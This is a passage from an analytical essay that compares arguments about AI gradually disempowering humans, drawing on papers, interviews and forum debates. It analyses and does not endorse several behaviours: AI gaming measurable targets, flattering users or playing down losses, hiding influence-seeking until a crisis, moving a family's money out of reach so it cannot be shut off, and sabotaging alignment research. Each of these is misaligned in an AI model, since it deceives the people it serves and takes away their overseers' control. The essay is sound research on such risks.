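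Both accounts include some negative feedback, so the accusation that they contain only positive feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolts, regulation, taxes and cultural norms, but expect them to be too weak. Jedlička is more convincing when he says they pay too little attention to conflict. They explain how AI surveillance and weapons might suppress an uprising, but say much less about what people might do in the years before governments have these tools.

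But conflict doesn't always lead to correction. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and textile factories continued to spread. The farm labourers were more successful. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines never returned on the old scale. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He warns against assuming that humanity will correct itself just because it usually has so far.

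Resistance is also more likely to succeed while others depend on the people who resist. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed people to write scripts. The strike was an example of negative feedback, but AI might remove the dependence that made it work.

Jedlička's examples therefore give more reason to expect an early struggle than a later rescue. That struggle could still be decisive if people used their remaining leverage to change laws and institutions in ways that were hard to reverse. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread uniformly across the world, and thinks Europe's tradition of regulation and social security could help it absorb job losses. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country that protected its citizens this way might become poorer and weaker than one that didn't.

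### Political money and new laws

AI companies and their investors are already trying to turn economic power into political power. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI and oppose those who don't. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Such a campaign might discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills even if its target won.

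The industry isn't united, though. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Rival donations could partly offset each other, but voters would be in a weak position if they relied mainly on one set of AI companies to protect them from another.

Politicians have sometimes defied the industry. Several large technology companies supported a ban on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject it in July 2025. In September, California passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December.

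But both states had started with stricter bills. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 after heavy lobbying, and New York's governor negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

These laws show that negative feedback exists, because people worried about AI and politicians responded. But the two state laws mostly concern catastrophic accidents and misuse, and neither would stop a bank from replacing its loan officers with AI. The European Union's AI Act is more relevant to human influence because it requires human oversight of AI in areas such as hiring and lending. The EU has postponed those requirements from August 2026 until at least December 2027. Officials said the technical standards weren't ready, but many companies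 had also campaigned for a delay.

Political spending is only indirect evidence that losses of human influence in different areas reinforce each other. Rich industries lobbied long before AI, and human executives and investors decided how to spend this money, so the spending mostly shows some people gaining influence over others. A better test would compare places where AI had replaced many workers with similar places where it hadn't. If politicians became less responsive to ordinary people in the first group than in the second, that would suggest that economic losses were spreading to politics.

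Research on industrial robots suggests that the opposite can happen, at least at first. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen concluded in 2018 that Donald Trump gained more support in parts of the United States where robots had replaced more workers. Politicians of both parties then promised to bring back manufacturing jobs. Voters who had lost economic influence used their political influence to get attention, as they would if *c* were negative, although attention didn't necessarily get them their jobs back. But the country still needed most of its people as workers and taxpayers, and politicians might have been less attentive if it hadn't.

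## Whether people can lose influence without misaligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues deliberately focus on what companies, governments and voters do, more than on AI itself. They think people could lose their influence even if no AI system misbehaves, so aligning AI systems, the usual goal of safety research, wouldn't be enough to protect them. Critics reply that people with aligned AI would see the danger coming and use the AI to stop it.

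### What each account requires of the AI

Kulveit and colleagues' most cautious claim is that people could be disempowered without *coordinated* power-seeking by AI, which still allows for many systems that each seek a little power on their own. They also say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment, though it may still be necessary. Their strongest claim is that disempowerment requires no deliberate action by AI at all, because people and institutions could cause it by following their own incentives.

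The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues describes people sliding into dependence on AI that does whatever they ask, and it treats that dependence as an existential risk in itself. It therefore comes close to the idea that people can lose influence without misaligned AI, even though its "Autonomous Economy" story ends with selfish AI systems harming people. Its remedies for racing include regulation and public control of AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues didn't expect technical work to be enough either.

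Both accounts therefore allow for people to lose control peacefully. In the 2025 account they lose leverage, while in the 2023 account they mainly lose know-how, although one loop in the 2023 story pushes out skilled people because business moves too fast for them.

An AI that manages a family's savings would behave differently depending on how well aligned it is. A fully obedient AI would invest as the family wants, tell them the truth and stop when told to. A mildly misaligned one would play down losses because calm customers give it better ratings, but it wouldn't resist if the family closed the account. A power-seeking one would move the money out of the family's reach so that they couldn't get rid of the AI.

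### AI that obeys

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people would probably lose control even if every AI obeyed its user. He divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to stay in control of the future while AI becomes better than they are at almost everything, and he thinks nobody knows how to do that.

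He imagines that everyone has a superintelligent AI. Because human checks would slow their companies down, owners give their AI a goal, such as making as much money as possible, and leave it alone. The AI systems never disobey, misunderstand their instructions or conspire against anyone, but eventually people make none of the important decisions.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that people would still own the AI, and that Chinese and American systems were unlikely to collude against humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't require the systems to collude. He argued that people would have to work together to resist the pressure to give up control, and that they probably couldn't. He also expects many people to set their AI free deliberately. He proposes adding a seventh claim to the six in the 2025 paper: AI systems will increasingly operate outside their owners' direct control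 because that is more efficient.

This seventh claim doesn't clearly distinguish supervising an AI from being able to take back control of it. Someone who leaves her pension with a fund manager for 20 years without supervising him can still withdraw the money. A critic similarly argues in the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an owner could let AI make money with no oversight and still keep the proceeds. Slow decisions are a disadvantage in competition, but it's less clear why an owner's final say would be, since it causes almost no delay until she uses it.

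People might sometimes have a reason to give up control over an AI they own. A supplier may prefer to sign a 30-year contract with an AI whose owner can't cancel the deal on a whim, just as investors may trust a central bank more when politicians can't overrule it. But this is a reason to give up control over particular promises, which is much less than giving up control over everything.

The critic adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, partly agrees. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says that a good future probably involves AI making most decisions, as long as people would approve if the AI asked them how it was doing. He worries that competition might lead to a future nobody would have approved of.

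### Asking the AI for help

If AI is honest and obedient, people can ask it whether they are about to lose their power. A shareholder could ask what a new company structure would do to her influence, and the AI would warn her and suggest how to vote. Wanting to keep her own power would be enough, and she wouldn't have to cooperate with anyone or care about humanity. Duvenaud calls good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope. Kulveit and colleagues also expect aligned AI to help, since their possible remedies include AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests.

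Duvenaud gives two reasons why advice from an honest AI might not be enough. The first is that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as before a world war. The second is that the market can reward the wrong thing. People who make clickbait know their videos waste viewers' time, but they lose their audience if they make something better, and giving each of them an honest AI wouldn't change that.

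The critic thinks coordination would be easier than this, because only a few countries and companies would have the most powerful AI. They would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke an agreement. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year while both hold back, but only 1 a year while both race. If one cheats, it gains 5 that year, but both race from then on. Holding back gives a country at least as many points on average as cheating if, each year, there is at least a 50 percent chance that the contest will continue.

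However, the threat of punishment deters cheating only if the cheated country can still retaliate. If a year's lead in AI were enough to win permanently, a country that cheated to get that lead could no longer be punished. The critic's argument is therefore stronger for slow changes, such as automating a civil service, than for a race to build a decisive weapon.

Even countries that want an agreement may not reach one. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors points out that they would have to divide the gains from cooperating, and there is often no obviously right way to do that. Some people might also knowingly make a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a century and then letting their AI do as it pleases. Even if an honest AI explained the bargain, they could still accept it. For example, the AI might tell them that a more powerful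 successor would beat the competition but had a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. Someone who accepted ten such gambles would have only about a 35 percent chance of avoiding a misaligned successor every time.

Duvenaud's second reason is that governments and companies may not let ordinary people have fully loyal AI. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help terrorists build bombs, but a government might also forbid it from helping people organize a very effective protest, while keeping an unrestricted version for itself. The AI would then obey the government and only partly obey its users. This seems to me more worrying than the coordination problem, because citizens might get good advice about everything except how to keep their government in check.

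The critic also thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have better AI to help them. A coup, by contrast, might be over before anyone could respond. Mowshowitz concedes that asking an aligned AI to solve the problem "could work", but warns that people might first do something they can't undo, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone. Duvenaud sees a race between AI making people better at coordinating and AI reducing their influence. AI's help may not do people much good if it comes after they have lost their influence.

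### Power for a few

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but questions why the people in charge would lose power too. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and the money and authority to act on those warnings. It therefore predicts that power will end up with a small group of people. It roughly estimates that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

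That comparison is a little odd, because solving alignment should also prevent most catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. But the question about the people in charge is a good one, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about it in their 2025 paper. In their chapter on the economy, they note that debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and say that AI systems might also gain a great deal of power at humans' expense. They don't show why a president with loyal AI would let that happen.

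Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than they control it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which he traces to medieval customs collectors. The king once had a say in what they collected and could spend the money, but now he has little influence over either. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, ministers might likewise end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

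AI could also obey different officials on different matters, as civil servants do, with courts settling disputes. The critic asks why ministers wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the AI's goals. They could do that only if they still had the authority and agreed on what to change. A divided government might leave the goals unchanged for years, although losing control might lead ministers to agree.

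Another commenter objected to the comparison with kings because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after an invasion. Later kings gave up power more peacefully, but they knew what could happen if they refused. The history of the monarchy may therefore be a better analogy for AI systems seizing power in some countries and the rest surrendering than for gradual disempowerment.

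The same commenter suggested that ideas also played a part. The French court read Voltaire because few supporters of the aristocracy were as witty. Kulveit thinks AI could similarly change what powerful people want, since the rich get their ideas from the culture around them. He says anonymous accounts run by people with very little money can influence what Elon Musk thinks. But AI would make wit far more common than it was in Voltaire's day. If pro-human groups paid for only 1 percent of AI-made content, that 1 percent might still be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose it because they liked its message better.

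Cultural change is still the best explanation of how everyone could lose power to obedient AI. If the last few people in charge came to believe that AI deserved to inherit the world, their AI would carry out their wish to hand over control. The critic also considers a related story, in which companies stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and eventually deceive themselves as well. The critic finds this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because companies need AI to be truthful about things they can check, and their own staff have strong reasons to want the truth.

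For most people, it might not matter much whether a thousand humans were in charge or none. But a thousand human rulers could have a change of heart, or have more generous children, and they would probably want clean air and water for themselves. Unlike in a coup, power could end up with those thousand people without anyone planning it. The critic agrees that this is a distinctive way for power to become concentrated.

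It could also make a coup easier. Someone who declares himself president today has to persuade soldiers to obey him, and they can phone one another to find out who is in charge. Duvenaud points out that with a robot army, whoever controlled the computer system would control the country. A few people might therefore gradually gain most of the power, and then one of them might seize the rest.

### AI that chases the wrong target

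*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, is the best-known earlier account of people losing control slowly. He starts from the fact that it's easier to train AI to achieve things people can measure than things they can't. For example, it's easier to train AI to reduce reported crimes than to make people safe. At first these goals mostly coincide, since preventing burglaries reduces reports of burglary. As AI becomes more capable, it finds other ways to improve the figures, such as discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

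People can fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually society becomes so complicated that they need AI to tell them whether the measures are working, and that AI is also optimized for a measure. Investors who want to improve the world might have AI advisers that are good at convincing them they have improved it. People would gradually lose the ability to steer society, although they might be getting richer and would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

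The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence, perhaps because doing so helped them perform well in training. They behave well while that is useful to them, until a war or some other crisis causes many of them to fail at once. Kulveit and colleagues summarize the essay as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That isn't quite right, since the passage they quote mentions "sudden breakdowns". Christiano was arguing against the idea that an AI would surprise its creators and quickly overpower everyone.

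The mild misalignment in the first half of the essay supports the 2025 argument in two ways. If AI has learned to tell people what they want to hear, they can't rely on it to warn them. Rich and powerful people would also get the same bad advice as everyone else, so they wouldn't necessarily end up with the power. Nobody in particular might hold it, while AI systems kept improving figures that no longer measured anything meaningful.

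*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a detailed version of this scenario, which the critic wrote to make the 2025 argument as plausible as possible. In it, about 20 companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that spends more than 99 percent of the resources it controls on its own pointless projects. People tell themselves that this is fine, because that is more comfortable than admitting they are part of the problem. Those who object tend to use less AI, so they become a shrinking minority.

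In this scenario, governments fail to stop the process because they can't check one another's AI. To verify that a rival's system would keep a promise, a country would need its own AI to inspect the rival's code and training data. The rival would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass on the rival's secrets. Most people also have less reason to insist on an agreement, since they aren't in danger of dying. The critic thinks the story is coherent but doubts that culture would change so much.

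The critic also doubts that AI would stay mildly misaligned for long. Companies could have millions of AIs research alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these AIs were reasonably well aligned, they would help build better-aligned successors. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, that would be power-seeking. But some might neither help nor sabotage, because they aimed only to produce results that people approved of. People would then need to tell good alignment research from research that merely looked good, which is the problem Christiano described.

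One of the paper's co-authors gives another reason why mild misalignment might last. Even if researchers solved alignment, the solution might make AI slower or more expensive, and competing companies might choose not to use it. A bank that used the safer AI might lose customers to one that didn't. How much this mattered would depend on the size of the disadvantage. A bank could probably survive a 1 percent increase in its costs, but not a 50 percent increase.

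The 2025 argument is most likely to apply to everyone, including the rich, with the mildly misaligned kind of AI out of the three. But the argument then assumes misalignment, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues hoped to avoid. Their co-author replies in the comments that this is an extremely weak condition, because today's AI isn't aligned either. That reply is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but a weaker defence of the claim that aligning each AI wouldn't be enough, unless people had a way to align AI and chose not to use it.

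### AI that seeks power

If AI systems seek power, the 2025 argument isn't needed to explain why people might lose it. The end of the 2023 story, with its selfish AI, and the second half of Christiano's essay both describe this case. Gradual disempowerment could still make a takeover more likely to succeed, since an AI that already ran the army and the power grid would leave people fewer ways to resist.

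Misalignment could also have worse consequences if the economy no longer needed people. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that if it still did, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. A power-seeking AI that couldn't repair its own data centres would have a reason to keep engineers alive. Duvenaud similarly says that even the worst human governments have killed only a small fraction of their people. Cambodia, which he mentions, is an exception. The Khmer Rouge depended on people to grow rice, yet caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of the population or more in less than four years. Being needed seems to give people some protection against a hostile ruler, but not much if that ruler is fanatical.

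Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects a mixture of gradual and sudden change, most likely with people losing some of their influence gradually before alignment fails or there is a much faster takeover. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80 percent, but doesn't say how much of that comes from each route. He also says the figure would be only 5 or 10 percent if he thought a future shaped by unrestrained competition would be valuable in itself, so his estimate depends on his values as well as his forecast.

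### What was distinctive in 2025

One way to compare the accounts is to ask whether fully obedient AI would prevent what each of them describes.

| Account | How the AI behaves | Would obedient AI prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow failure, Christiano, 2019 | It pursues what people can measure | Mostly, because it would pursue what they meant and tell them the truth |
| Sudden failure, Christiano, 2019 | It seeks influence | Yes |
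| Production web, Critch and Russell, 2023 | It pursues goals learned from executives | Partly, because shareholders could protect themselves |
| Enfeeblement, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | It does what people ask | No, because people would still stop learning |
| Selfish AI, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | It spreads at people's expense | Mostly, though it could still replace workers |
| Gradual disempowerment, 2025 | It replaces people, whether or not it is aligned | Perhaps for rulers and owners, but not for most people |

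The claim that alignment isn't enough therefore predates 2025. Russell had said in 2019 that well-designed machines wouldn't stop people from becoming enfeebled, and Critch had argued in 2021 that aligning a particular company's AI wouldn't stop the production web. Kulveit and colleagues gave a different reason, which is that obedient AI makes most people's work unnecessary, and better alignment would only make it a better replacement for them. In Christiano's account, by contrast, people lose control because AI pursues something they didn't really want. In the 2025 account, a company's AI could understand exactly what an unemployed accountant wants and still have no reason to provide it, because she doesn't give it orders.
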